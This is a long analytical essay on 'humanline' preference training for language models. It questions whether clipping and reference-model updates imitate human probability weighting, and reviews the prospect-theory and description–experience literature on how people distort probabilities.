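The raw win rates are also less favourable to the humanline variant. For KTO, it gained only 0.6 points over offline training and stayed almost 5 points below online training. Its answers were 15% shorter than the offline model's, so the length correction helped it. Correcting for length is standard and reasonable, since a judge's preference for long answers doesn't show that they are better. But whether the humanline model matched the online one depends on how accurate the correction is.

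The online GRPO baseline was weaker than GRPO can be. To keep the data comparable, Liu and colleagues used groups of two answers, the best and worst of eight, so every advantage was either +1 or −1. They acknowledge that this gives up one of GRPO's strengths, its use of graded scores.

The fixed dataset was also unusually close to the policy. Its answers came from another copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model that training started from, so the offline data resembled what the policy would have written at the first step. This similarity turned out not to be essential. When Liu and colleagues used answers by Google's Gemma2-9B-Instruct instead, the humanline scores were 26.3 for DPO, 22.2 for KTO and 24.2 for GRPO.

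### A larger model and the quality of the data

The choice of data mattered more for Gemma2-27B-Instruct, which has 27 billion parameters. These are the results for DPO:

| Training of the 27B model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Offline, answers by Llama3-8B | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| Offline humanline, answers by Llama3-8B | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Offline, answers by Gemma2-9B | 56.6 | 45.2 |
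| Offline humanline, answers by Gemma2-9B | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

With the better dataset, humanline training matched online training on the corrected score, but its raw win rate was almost 13 points lower. With the worse dataset, its corrected score was 10 points below that of online training. Changing the dataset improved ordinary offline training by 8 points, about as much as the humanline changes improved training on the Llama answers. A developer who can make only one of these changes would do about equally well with either.

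Liu and colleagues stress that their method does not work with all data. Training on the quarter of answers whose tokens had the lowest average log-probability under the starting model gave clearly worse results than training on the rest, so a low average is a useful warning sign. The typical token in that quarter had a probability of between 36% and 70%. Fixed data can therefore replace fresh samples when it resembles what the model might have written. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on unlikely answers to clipping, which removes more tokens from those answers and leaves less to learn from.

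### Mathematics and training speed

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. The reward depended mostly on whether the final answer was correct. One run sampled new answers at every step. Another sampled 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, so the model often learned from answers generated by an older version of itself. Training on these older answers made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. The humanline variant caught up with online training within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both solved 59.3% (±1.9 points) of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems.

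Chicago Booth describes this as a dramatic reduction in computing requirements. But the total number of answers was the same, because each round of sampling was 64 times larger. The possible saving comes from letting some machines generate answers while others train, so neither group has to wait. Liu and colleagues leave open how large that saving is.

In the instruction-following experiment, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The humanline variant took about twice as long as offline GRPO, making it over six times faster than online training. Large developers often generate text and train at the same time, but the online runs did not, so the advantage would probably be smaller in a well-organised system. The offline runs also started with a dataset that others had already generated and scored.

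The two tasks needed different schedules for updating the reference model. For instructions, updating at every step worked well, and the score fell only when the interval exceeded four steps. For mathematics, updating at every step made the reward collapse, and Liu and colleagues needed intervals of 12 to 24 steps. They attributed this to the model's small size. A dependence on model size is easier to explain if the interval controls the stability of training than if the updates imitate people's changing expectations.

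### Where the improvement comes from

Without updates to the reference model, humanline training did no better than ordinary offline training. Clipping closed the gap to online training that remained after the updates were added. So most of the improvement comes from the updates, the component that has least to do with probability weighting.

Updating the reference model can help for reasons unrelated to psychology. In DPO, a pair of answers has less influence on training once the policy has learned to favour the preferred one. Suppose the log ratio of policy to reference probability is 30 higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. With a β of 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If the reference model is only one step old, the difference might be 1 and the weight 0.48. Frequent updates therefore let the policy keep learning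 from pairs that would have little influence in ordinary DPO. They also remove the pull back towards the original model.

For KTO, log ratios this small would lie on the nearly straight middle part of the S-shaped curve, so the curvature that seemed so important in 2024 would hardly affect humanline KTO. The two sets of results are consistent if training needs some limit on extreme changes, which the curve provides in KTO and clipping provides in humanline KTO.

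The comparison between online and offline training has a related problem. Liu and colleagues replaced the reference model whenever the policy generated a new batch of answers in the online runs, but never replaced it in the ordinary offline runs. Part of the gap between the two could come from this difference rather than from fresh data.

With fixed data, they tried one other way of updating the reference model, copying the policy after an update instead of before it, and this worked much worse. They conclude that how the reference model is updated matters. But they report copying every 1,024 steps, while one pass through 10,000 pairs takes only about 313 updates of 32 pairs. If a step means an update and training made one pass, the reference model never changed. A fair comparison would use the same interval for both kinds of copying.

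Clipping is the part of humanline DPO that is supposed to represent human probability weighting, and the results barely depend on the exact limits. Liu and colleagues tried five ranges, with lower limits from 0.14 to 0.37 and upper limits from 4.5 to 20. The corrected win rates all lay between 22.6 and 24.8, with standard errors of about 1.3. Removing the limits altogether hurt performance. One would expect these results if clipping protects training from a few extreme tokens, because any reasonable limits would then work.

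The clipping range in the main experiments, 0.22 to 4.48, is symmetric on the logarithmic scale that the method uses, because 0.22 is about 1/4.48. The limit is therefore the same factor whether a token's probability has risen or fallen. Chicago Booth describes the clipping as uneven limits that make the model imitate the way people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. The method allows uneven limits, but the main experiments don't use them.

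Ethayarajh and colleagues had already found almost the same range in 2024 without appealing to probability weighting. When they ran PPO on fixed data with a fixed reference model, limits of 0.25 and 4 worked best. They listed this among their tricks for stabilizing training.

None of the experiments varies gamma, so none compares a human value of gamma with a value of 1. Gamma drops out of the derivation before the clipping rule.

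The experiments also used no human judges. A reward model chose the better answers in the instruction data, a program checked the mathematics, and GPT-4.1 judged the final models. Human judgement entered only through what these models had learned in training. KTO did get a small human evaluation, in which paid annotators compared answers from a KTO model and a DPO model with reference answers, on 214 prompts for each. They preferred the KTO model's answers 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62% of the time. This difference was significant, but GPT-4's judgements did not show a significant difference. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons, so human judges might rank humanline and online models differently from GPT-4.1. Even then, their preferences would not show how they perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs.

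### Other explanations for the success of online training

Liu and colleagues list three explanations that earlier researchers had offered for the advantage of online training. Online data may cover the relevant outputs better. Online methods may train a model to write good answers, while offline methods mainly train it to tell good answers from bad ones. Or online methods may search a simpler set of possible policies.

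The humanline results are some evidence against the coverage explanation. If a model can reach the same score from a fixed dataset, it did not need fresh samples in that setting. But the successful datasets came from models that write much like the policy, so they probably covered most of what it was likely to write. The failures with unlikely answers, and with Llama's answers for the 27B model, are also what we would expect if the coverage explanation were right. The perceptual account does not clearly explain any of these cases better.

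A more surprising explanation concerns the objective hidden inside GRPO. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, examined training in which every answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, here √(p(1 − p)), makes an increase in p count for more when p is close to 0 or 1. Adding up these increases shows that GRPO, in the ideal case of very large groups, maximises the average over questions of

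2 × arcsin(√p)

instead of the average of p itself. If this curve is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it looks strikingly like the human weighting function:

| True probability | Decision weight of the median student in 1992 | Rescaled GRPO curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The curve follows from dividing by a standard deviation and would be the same if people had no bias at all, so its resemblance to human probability weighting is not further evidence that successful training methods imitate people. The resemblance is also weaker in practice. With 64 answers per question, as in the original GRPO work, Davis and Recht's formula gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.026. With the eight answers that Liu and colleagues used for mathematics, the weight is about 0.013, close to the true probability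 of 0.01.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this curve to plain p. For a single question, the best policy is the same under either, because both curves rise with p. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would also end up with the same policy. The choice of curve matters when a model has to do worse on some questions to do better on others, and it can change how training proceeds. Davis and Recht expect the best choice to vary with the task.

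This hidden objective cannot explain the instruction-following results, because each group there contained two answers and the advantages were always +1 and −1. But it does show that a training method can easily acquire a curve that looks like the human one by accident, so a similar shape is weak evidence about causes.

### Whether GLM-5 used humanline training

According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh said that GLM-5, a prominent Chinese coding model, used a combination of online and humanline training. If its developers did adopt the method, that would be a test at a far larger scale, with 744 billion parameters.

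The developers' own technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a similar method but does not credit humanline. When the model is trained to carry out long tasks, some machines generate outputs while others update the policy. The generating machines receive the new policy only periodically, so a long output may come from several successive versions of the policy. For each token, the training algorithm divides the current policy's probability by the probability recorded when the token was generated. If the ratio is outside a fixed range, the token has no effect on the update.

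Like humanline clipping, this rule limits the ratio on both sides and compares the policy with a recent version of itself. The team says the rule is meant to prevent instability when the policy has moved too far from the version that wrote the text. They compare it to IcePop, an earlier technique for masking tokens, and do not cite humanline, KTO or prospect theory.

GLM-5's developers use IcePop itself in a separate stage that trains reasoning. The ratio in that stage compares the probabilities that the training software and the text-generation software compute for the same version of the model. The algorithm discards tokens for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This comparison doesn't involve human perception. GLM-5 is some evidence that such limits are practical in very large systems, but its developers say they use them for stability.

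### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start by separating the effect of new data from the effect of frequently updating the reference model. They could train on fixed and on newly written answers, with and without frequent updates to the reference model, and with and without clipping. Comparing these eight combinations would show how much of the online advantage remains when only the data differs.

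Testing whether the human distortion of probabilities helps requires varying gamma while holding the strength of the regularisation constant. The researchers would have to replace clipping with the random rejection rule behind it, and apply only the first of that rule's two tests so that gamma does not cancel out. They could compare gamma values of 0.61 (the human median), 1, and 1.5, which distorts in the opposite direction. They would adjust the threshold so that every version rejected the same share of tokens, and include a control that rejected that share at random. If 0.61 did best, the human distortion would explain part of the improvement. If 1 and 1.5 did just as well, it would not. If random rejection also did as well, training on fewer tokens would be enough to produce the improvement.

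Such differences might be small. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points and the errors are independent, detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five would take about seven times as many test prompts as AlpacaEval 2 provides.

The most direct test would measure how people perceive a model's probabilities and check whether this predicts which training settings they prefer. Researchers could show participants samples of a model's answers and ask how often they think it produces answers of various kinds, to estimate how strongly each person distorts the probabilities. They could then train models with different values of gamma and have the participants compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the perceptual account, the more strongly a person distorts probabilities, the further below 1 the gamma of their preferred model should be. If clipping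 and syncing only stabilise training, the best settings should depend on the model, the learning rate and the age of the data, but not on the person. The experiment would also answer Liu and colleagues' question of whether gamma should be personalised.

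## How people distort probabilities, and whether this carries over to AI outputs

Liu and colleagues take their weighting function from studies of gambles for money in which participants were shown the odds. Psychologists and economists have measured that function hundreds of times since 1992. They have also found that people who learn the odds from experience, as chatbot users mostly do, often distort them in the opposite direction.

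### When people know the odds

Tversky and Kahneman got their medians of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses from 12 male and 13 female students at Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Over three one-hour sessions, each student valued 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses. The screen showed every gamble's average payout, so students could go by the average without calculating it. Each student was paid a flat 25 dollars regardless of their choices. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by saying that, in their experience, people choose in much the same way when the outcome affects their pay.

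The median student valued a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars at 14 dollars, but a 95% chance at only 78. For losses, the median student would have paid 8 dollars to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100, but only 84 to avoid a 95% chance. So people tend to gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses, and to avoid risk with likely gains and unlikely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. The other three took risks with unlikely losses, and one of them also turned down unlikely gains, as someone who neglected rare events would. Some of this variation is noise, since the correlation between students' valuations of the same gamble on different days averaged only 0.55.

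Twenty-five graduate students are a small sample for a claim about human perception, but the basic pattern has held up well. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the pooled data, 94% of the results for single problems replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems. The overweighting of small probabilities appeared in every country. Most effects were weaker than in 1979, and the flip between gains and losses was the least reliable. They compared the shares of people who picked each option and did not estimate gamma, so their results are stronger evidence for the direction of the distortion than for its size.

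The best source on the size of the distortion is *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which covers 812 estimates from 166 papers and about 52,000 people. It pools several weighting formulas that share a sensitivity parameter. Like gamma, this parameter is 1 when there is no distortion, and lower values mean that people respond too little to differences in probability. The average was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.70. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues estimated a 99.2% chance that a new study would find a value below 1.

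That narrow interval describes the average, and individual studies vary far more. The study features Imai and colleagues recorded, such as the country, the type of participant and the kind of reward, explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best predictor is how the researchers asked the question. Studies that list sure amounts beside a gamble, as the 1992 experiment did, tend to find more distortion. Studies in which the probabilities change down the list find less, and a fair share of those find the opposite distortion. Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies could be responsible. Even so, there is no single human value of gamma for a developer to use.

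Whether a person would prefer the 1,000-dollar ticket to the sure 40 dollars depends on which estimates are used. With the average parameters from the meta-analysis, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.041 instead of the 0.055 from 1992. If value is linear in dollars, the ticket is worth 41 dollars, one dollar more than the sure 40. But the meta-analysis also found that the value of money flattens out faster than the 1992 exponent of 0.88 implies. With its average exponent of about 0.67, the ticket is worth roughly 9 dollars, slightly less than its average payout. A person with these parameters would take the sure 40 dollars despite weighting the 1% chance at about four times its size. This calculation relies on the averages more than the data justify, because few experiments include probabilities this small and a real person may not have every average parameter at once.

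### When people learn the odds by trying

All of the studies in that meta-analysis gave people the probabilities. Hertwig and colleagues compared students who read the odds with students who sampled outcomes by pressing buttons. In one problem, which resembles the risk of a faulty output, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

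Later work found a smaller gap than the earlier study by Hertwig and colleagues, which had used problems picked to reveal a difference if there was one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) collected more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 points when counting choices that fit underweighting of the rarest outcome, and 13.4 when counting choices that fit the 1992 parameters. The gap averaged about 20 points when one option was certain but only about 7.5 when both were risky, where it nearly disappeared on the underweighting measure. If this carries over to AI, the gap should affect someone deciding whether to rely on a model or do the job herself more than someone choosing between two models.

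Small samples are the largest cause, according to Wulff and colleagues. The median person drew 20 times before choosing, or 14 times when one option was certain. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never came up. The outcomes that the students in the 2004 experiment happened to see also clearly affected their choices. When an option's rare outcome was bad, they chose that option 92% of the time if they had seen the outcome less often than its probability implies, and 50% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected.

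Researchers have disagreed about whether the gap remains once samples are accurate. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace the dispute to Fox and Hadar, who suggested in 2006 that sampling error caused the gap. The meta-analysis provides evidence against sampling error being the full explanation. Experimenters who reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times or by forcing the draws to match the true odds, still found gaps of 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. Wulff and colleagues also identified 3,681 choices in which a person's sample happened to match the true probability to within a tenth. Six problems had enough of these choices to analyse separately, and the gap remained in five.

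These figures don't show what percentage of the gap comes from small samples. The gap left after correcting for sampling error is 14.8 points, which can't be a remainder of the overall average because that average is only 9.7. The corrected experiments used different problems, and many of them probably offered an option with a certain outcome, for which the ordinary gap is about 20 points. Some of the corrections also changed more than sampling error. For instance, people who choose when to stop sampling give extra weight to what they saw last, and this tendency disappears when the experimenter sets the number of draws.

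It is also unclear whether people who sample distort what they have seen. Wulff and colleagues listed 32 analyses of how people weight the frequencies they experienced. Twelve found underweighting of rare events, 14 found overweighting, and the rest fell in between or were inconclusive. For choices between a certain and a risky option, their own analysis suggested that people weight observed frequencies roughly at face value. People could produce this pattern without thinking about probabilities, by averaging the payoffs they have seen from each option and picking the option with the higher average. People who choose this way are treating their evidence sensibly, and if they seem to underweight rare events, it is because their samples contain too few of them.

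### What twenty answers reveal

A chatbot user is more like the students who pressed buttons than those who read the odds. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a certain fault, and each user has seen 20 independent outputs. The chance that a given user has seen no fault is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

| Faulty outputs among 20 | Share of users | Fault rate in the user's own experience |
|---|---|---|
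| None | 81.8% | 0% |
| One | 16.5% | 5% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 10% or more |

The experienced rate averages exactly 1% across all users, but no individual user has experienced that rate. A weighting function turns each true probability into one decision weight, so it can't describe users whose experienced rates differ. The 1992 function gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055, which is about right for the sixth of users who have encountered the fault once. For the four-fifths who have never encountered it, the function gets both the direction and the size of the distortion wrong.

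A user would need about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once. The table's figures also depend on her recognising every fault she sees. If she notices only half, her chance of noticing none in 20 outputs rises to 90%. Fluent but false answers are easy to miss, so even a heavy user can believe she has seen no faults.

Liu and colleagues start from a curve that overweights rare extremes. But if users judge a model from small samples, an objective that copies their perception should give most rare outputs less weight than their true probability, and often none. An objective that copied the perception of the 82% would ignore the fault completely. Developers are unlikely to want this, but it follows from the same principle of matching perceived probabilities.

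This argument applies best to casual users. A paid rater who has checked 1,000 outputs from the same model should have seen the fault about ten times, and the chance that she has never seen it is about 1 in 23,000. People also hear about AI failures from the news and from friends, which could make rare faults seem common. A developer could also tell users the fault rate, which they would then tend to overweight, as people do when they read the odds. Giving people both the odds and a sample of outcomes may work better than giving them either alone. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider (2024) in which people read the full odds and also saw samples drawn from each option, and their insensitivity to probability disappeared.

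### How accurate people think a model is

The table shows what users would believe if they relied only on what they had seen. Cognitive scientists have also measured people's beliefs about AI answers directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to an answer internally. They call the difference the calibration gap. They also examined how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works.

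The calibration gap compares users' confidence in a model with the model's internal confidence, so it doesn't directly measure how much users overestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, its internal confidence averages 80%, and users are 90% confident in its answers. The calibration gap is 10 points, but users overestimate the model's accuracy by 20. If the model's internal confidence were also 90%, the calibration gap would be zero, but users would still overestimate its accuracy by 20 points.

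People who overestimate accuracy underestimate faults, so the finding fits the account based on small samples. But it could easily have a different cause. Participants rated their confidence in answers in front of them, and a confident tone can be persuasive whether or not someone has used the model before. Steyvers suggests training models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. This should help people who misjudge individual answers, but it would do less for someone who doesn't know about a rare fault because she has never come across it.

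These measurements also concern belief errors, and decision weights can distort choices in the opposite direction. Suppose a user believes that a model is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%. If she weights her belief as the median student did in 1992, she acts as if the chance were 71%. She would then overestimate the model's accuracy in a survey but rely on it too little when making choices. Researchers would have to measure beliefs and choices in the same people to find out which distortion is larger. They would also have to ask specifically about rare outcomes, because a user's estimate of overall accuracy is a poor guide to how likely she thinks a dangerous answer is.

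### From money to text, and from averages to people

Only about 5% of the estimates in the 2025 meta-analysis come from experiments with rewards other than money, mainly health and time. The few comparisons with money give mixed results. Wulff and colleagues list a 2016 study by Lejarraga and others in which people read the odds for both monetary and medical problems. The sensitivity parameter was 0.89 for money and 0.20 for medicine, so people paid much less attention to the probabilities in the medical problems. A study by Kemel and Travers, in which people learned by sampling, found much smaller differences between money and time (0.68 and 0.59 in one version). The curve seems to carry over to some outcomes but not others, and these studies don't show which group a chatbot's answers belong to.

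Whether the curve should carry over also depends on what causes it. People may find gambles hard to evaluate and respond cautiously to numbers they can't easily process. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Oprea (2024) removed the risk from the gambles but kept the calculation equally complicated, and found the same insensitivity. If complexity is the cause, there is little reason to expect the same curve in people reading a chatbot's answer, because they have no probabilities to process. If the curve reflects a more general way of perceiving uncertainty, as Liu and colleagues assume, it is more likely to apply to text.

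An average curve can also describe a population well without describing many of its members. In the 19-country replication, Ruggeri and colleagues looked at each person's answers to pairs of related problems. Prospect theory alone could explain 47% of these pairs, prospect theory and expected utility theory explained about 44% equally well, and neither explained the remaining 9%. People most often had five pairs that only prospect theory could explain, compared with two in an earlier study by Millroth and others, which tested people in a single country, most of them with low numeracy.

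Suppose half of a model's users have a gamma of 1 and the other half have a gamma of 0.4. The first group gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.01, and the second gives it about 0.11. The average is 0.06, close to the 0.055 that a gamma of 0.61 produces, so a developer who saw only the average would conclude that the 1992 curve fits these users well. But an objective with a gamma of 0.61 would give the rare outcome more than five times the weight the first group gives it, and about half the weight the second group does.

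## Whether people stand by their distorted choices

A person who pays $40 for a 1% chance of $1,000 may like long shots, or she may be making a mistake she would want an adviser to correct. Her choice alone doesn't show which. Economists have tried to tell the two apart by taking the risk out of gambles, and by showing people where their choices conflict with rules they accept.

### Gambles without the risk

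Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to put a value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held 25 dollars each and 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, a person received the contents of one randomly chosen box, which gave her a 10% chance of 25 dollars. Under the other rule, she received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is 2.50 dollars for certain. Oprea calls this a mirror of the lottery. It involves no chance, so anyone who values it at more or less than 2.50 dollars is making a mistake, whatever her attitude to risk.

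In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. With lotteries, they overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, with the reverse for losses, as prospect theory predicts. The same pattern appeared with the mirrors and was on average 97% as strong. Only 14% made the errors prospect theory predicts with lotteries but not with mirrors, while 59% made them with mirrors and no more strongly with lotteries. People whose valuations of the mirrors were further off also tended to value the lotteries further from their average payout (a correlation of 0.62).

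Difficult sums don't seem to be the cause, since the results barely changed when another 90 people saw sets of 4 boxes instead of 100. Among 113 university students, who had more training and five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker in both versions and 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough guess. He concludes that we can learn little from theories such as prospect theory about what is good for people, and that nobody should build them into measures of welfare. If he is right, an AI objective that uses the weighting function would mostly reproduce people's rough guesses.

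### How much of the pattern was confusion

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed these data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025). Oprea's participants answered comprehension questions about a lottery before they valued the lotteries, and about a mirror before they valued the mirrors, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

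Simonsohn explains on his blog, Data Colada, how careless answers alone could produce the pattern. Suppose the possible values run from 0 to 25 dollars. Someone who picks at random will, on average, value a 10% chance of 25 dollars at 12.50, five times its average payout, and a 90% chance at the same 12.50, a little over half its average payout. Anyone who answers this way for both lotteries and mirrors also adds to the correlation between them. Many people seem to have answered carelessly. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of 25 dollars above 90% of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who passed every comprehension question, the figure was 12%.

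In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) says that the critics got their result by switching from means to medians. Among people with no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of the mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of the individual errors are in that direction. Lottery and mirror valuations also remain correlated. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that their answers improved as they went along.

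Both sides describe the data correctly, but the mean is the weaker evidence here because it is very sensitive to careless answers. If 80% of people value the 2.50-dollar mirror correctly and 20% answer at random, the mean is 4.50 dollars, close to the 4.66 dollars that the 1992 weighting function gives for the lottery.

Simple choices avoid this problem, because random answers to "$2.50 or a 10% chance of $25?" push the result towards an even split. But experiments with simple choices have not settled the matter. In Wu's own experiment, which Data Colada summarises, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the risk was real, but not with mirrors. Only about half of them took the 10% gamble, so they showed little preference for long shots. But Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices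 between lotteries.

The largest test, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It examined small-stakes caution and the common ratio effect, a classic sign of distorted probabilities. Suppose a person can have 23 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 30. She then chooses again with both chances cut to a fifth, between a 20% chance of 23 dollars and a 16% chance of 30. Expected utility theory requires the same choice both times, because dividing both expected utilities by five doesn't change which is larger. Under the median probability weights from 1992, the choice reverses. If value is linear in dollars, the 80% chance is worth about 18 dollars, less than the sure 23, but the 16% chance is worth 7.0 dollars and the 20% chance only 6.0.

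The riskless versions replaced the chance of a prize with a guaranteed payment of the same fraction of that prize. Bernheim and colleagues set the amounts so that a person who always took the higher average payout would choose the safe option half the time and show no common ratio effect.

| Version of the experiment | Safe choices, real risk | Safe choices, no risk | Common ratio effect, real risk | Common ratio effect, no risk |
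|---|---|---|---|---|
| People simply chose | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| People first wrote down what each option could pay | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Display modelled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
| The same display, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

When there is real risk, the results hardly depend on the version, but when there is none, they mostly disappear once people notice this. The written descriptions support this. When people described a riskless option as risky, they chose the "safe" one 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that it had no risk. So choices about mirrors resemble choices about lotteries largely because some people mistake the mirrors for lotteries.

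This removes much of the support for Oprea's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the distortion reflects a preference. Bernheim and colleagues did not measure how much people value long shots for their own sake, and they stress that a choice can pass their tests and still be a poor one. People who had correctly written down the odds and payoffs of a real gamble were more cautious than those who had not, so misreading the odds can't explain their caution. But in the riskless tasks, which had a right answer, people whose written descriptions were correct still made about a quarter of the wrong choices.

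Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* makes the more modest point that prospect theory has always described behaviour and that economists have long been unsure what explains that behaviour. The mirror experiments are no longer good evidence that probability weighting is mainly error, but nobody has shown that it is mainly preference.

### Doing one's best with a blurred view

In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber took a more direct approach and asked people how sure they were of their decisions. They use the term cognitive uncertainty for a person's doubt about which choice is best given her own preferences. People with more of it respond less to differences in probability, as a flattened weighting function describes. A person who can't work out what a gamble is worth to her may value it close to some default, and so pay too much when the chance of winning is poor and offer too little when it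 is good.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that these answers measure what they seem to. They asked 600 people why they were less than fully confident, and for half of the risky choices the top reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. The outcome of any gamble is uncertain, so someone who has chosen perfectly well could give the same reason.

In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the exercise with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that ranked this reason highest, people went on to say that the risk made it hard to tell which option was best. In the other 26%, they said they had only been reporting that the outcome was uncertain. Enke and Graeber also looked at 948 problems from an earlier study in which people faced each problem five times in a row. The more the gamble's payout varied, the less consistent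 people's choices were.

They concede that doubt is not proof of a mistake, and that some of their earlier work was imprecise about this. They now suggest that the anomalies may reflect imperfect information rather than error or unusual tastes. On this view, the person who takes the ticket is doing her best with an imprecise sense of what it is worth.

Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart had already given this idea a mathematical form in 2016. In their model, distorting probabilities is the best response to noise in one's own perception. A simplified example shows how that can be. Suppose the tickets a person comes across win 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and her impression of any one ticket is typically off by 10 points. The best straight-line correction of her impression is

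best estimate = k × impression + (1 − k) × 0.30

where k = 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.10²), or about 0.86. A ticket that looks like 1% to her should count as 5%, and one that looks like 90% should count as 82%. She has good reason to treat an apparent 1% as 5%, because some of the tickets that look that bad are better ones that she has misread. Choosing between options makes a correction more important, since the option that looks best is often the one that noise has flattered.

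An assistant that reads the 1% accurately has no error to correct for. If it uses her 5% anyway, it values the ticket at 50 dollars, turns down the 40, and loses her 30 dollars on average. An assistant whose own readings are noisy should adjust them based on its own errors. If it has to guess the chance from a few past draws and is typically off by 20 points, k falls to 0.61 and an apparent 1% should count as about 12%. That adjustment is part of estimating the true probability, and a developer can't infer its size from the human value of gamma.

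It is hard to say how much of people's behavior noise explains. Oprea found that people who answered the same question inconsistently also showed more of the prospect-theory pattern, as noise models predict. But Simonsohn's explanation, in which careless people drift towards the middle of the scale, predicts the same result. And since someone who sees "1%" on a screen reads the number correctly, the noise would have to enter when she works out what a 1% chance is worth to her.

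It may not matter much for an AI assistant whether a person's choice counts as a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew exactly what the person cares about and could optimise perfectly would choose differently for her. A busy person's shortcut can be sensible and still be improvable. People use assistants largely to save themselves the effort of choosing better, so an assistant has little reason to copy a choice just because it was sensible given the person's limits.

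### When people can change their minds

One could also show people that their choices conflict and see how they respond. In a similar study in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for the rules of expected utility theory, and many kept breaking the rules. For decades, economists mostly took this as a sign that such choices express real preferences.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first paid people to pick the general rules, or axioms, that they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries designed to bring out violations. When someone's choices broke a rule she had picked, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

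Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants picked all six axioms and another 17% picked five. Some participants may just like rules in general, because about 35% also picked at least one of the control rules that the researchers had mixed in. In the 2019 version of the paper, they found that a majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit. They concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes.

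Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used decisions closer to ordinary life. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, pointed out inconsistencies, and let the students reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted the axioms better, with one exception involving a counterfactual reference point. The students had no money at stake, but it would be hard to run a retirement experiment in which they did.

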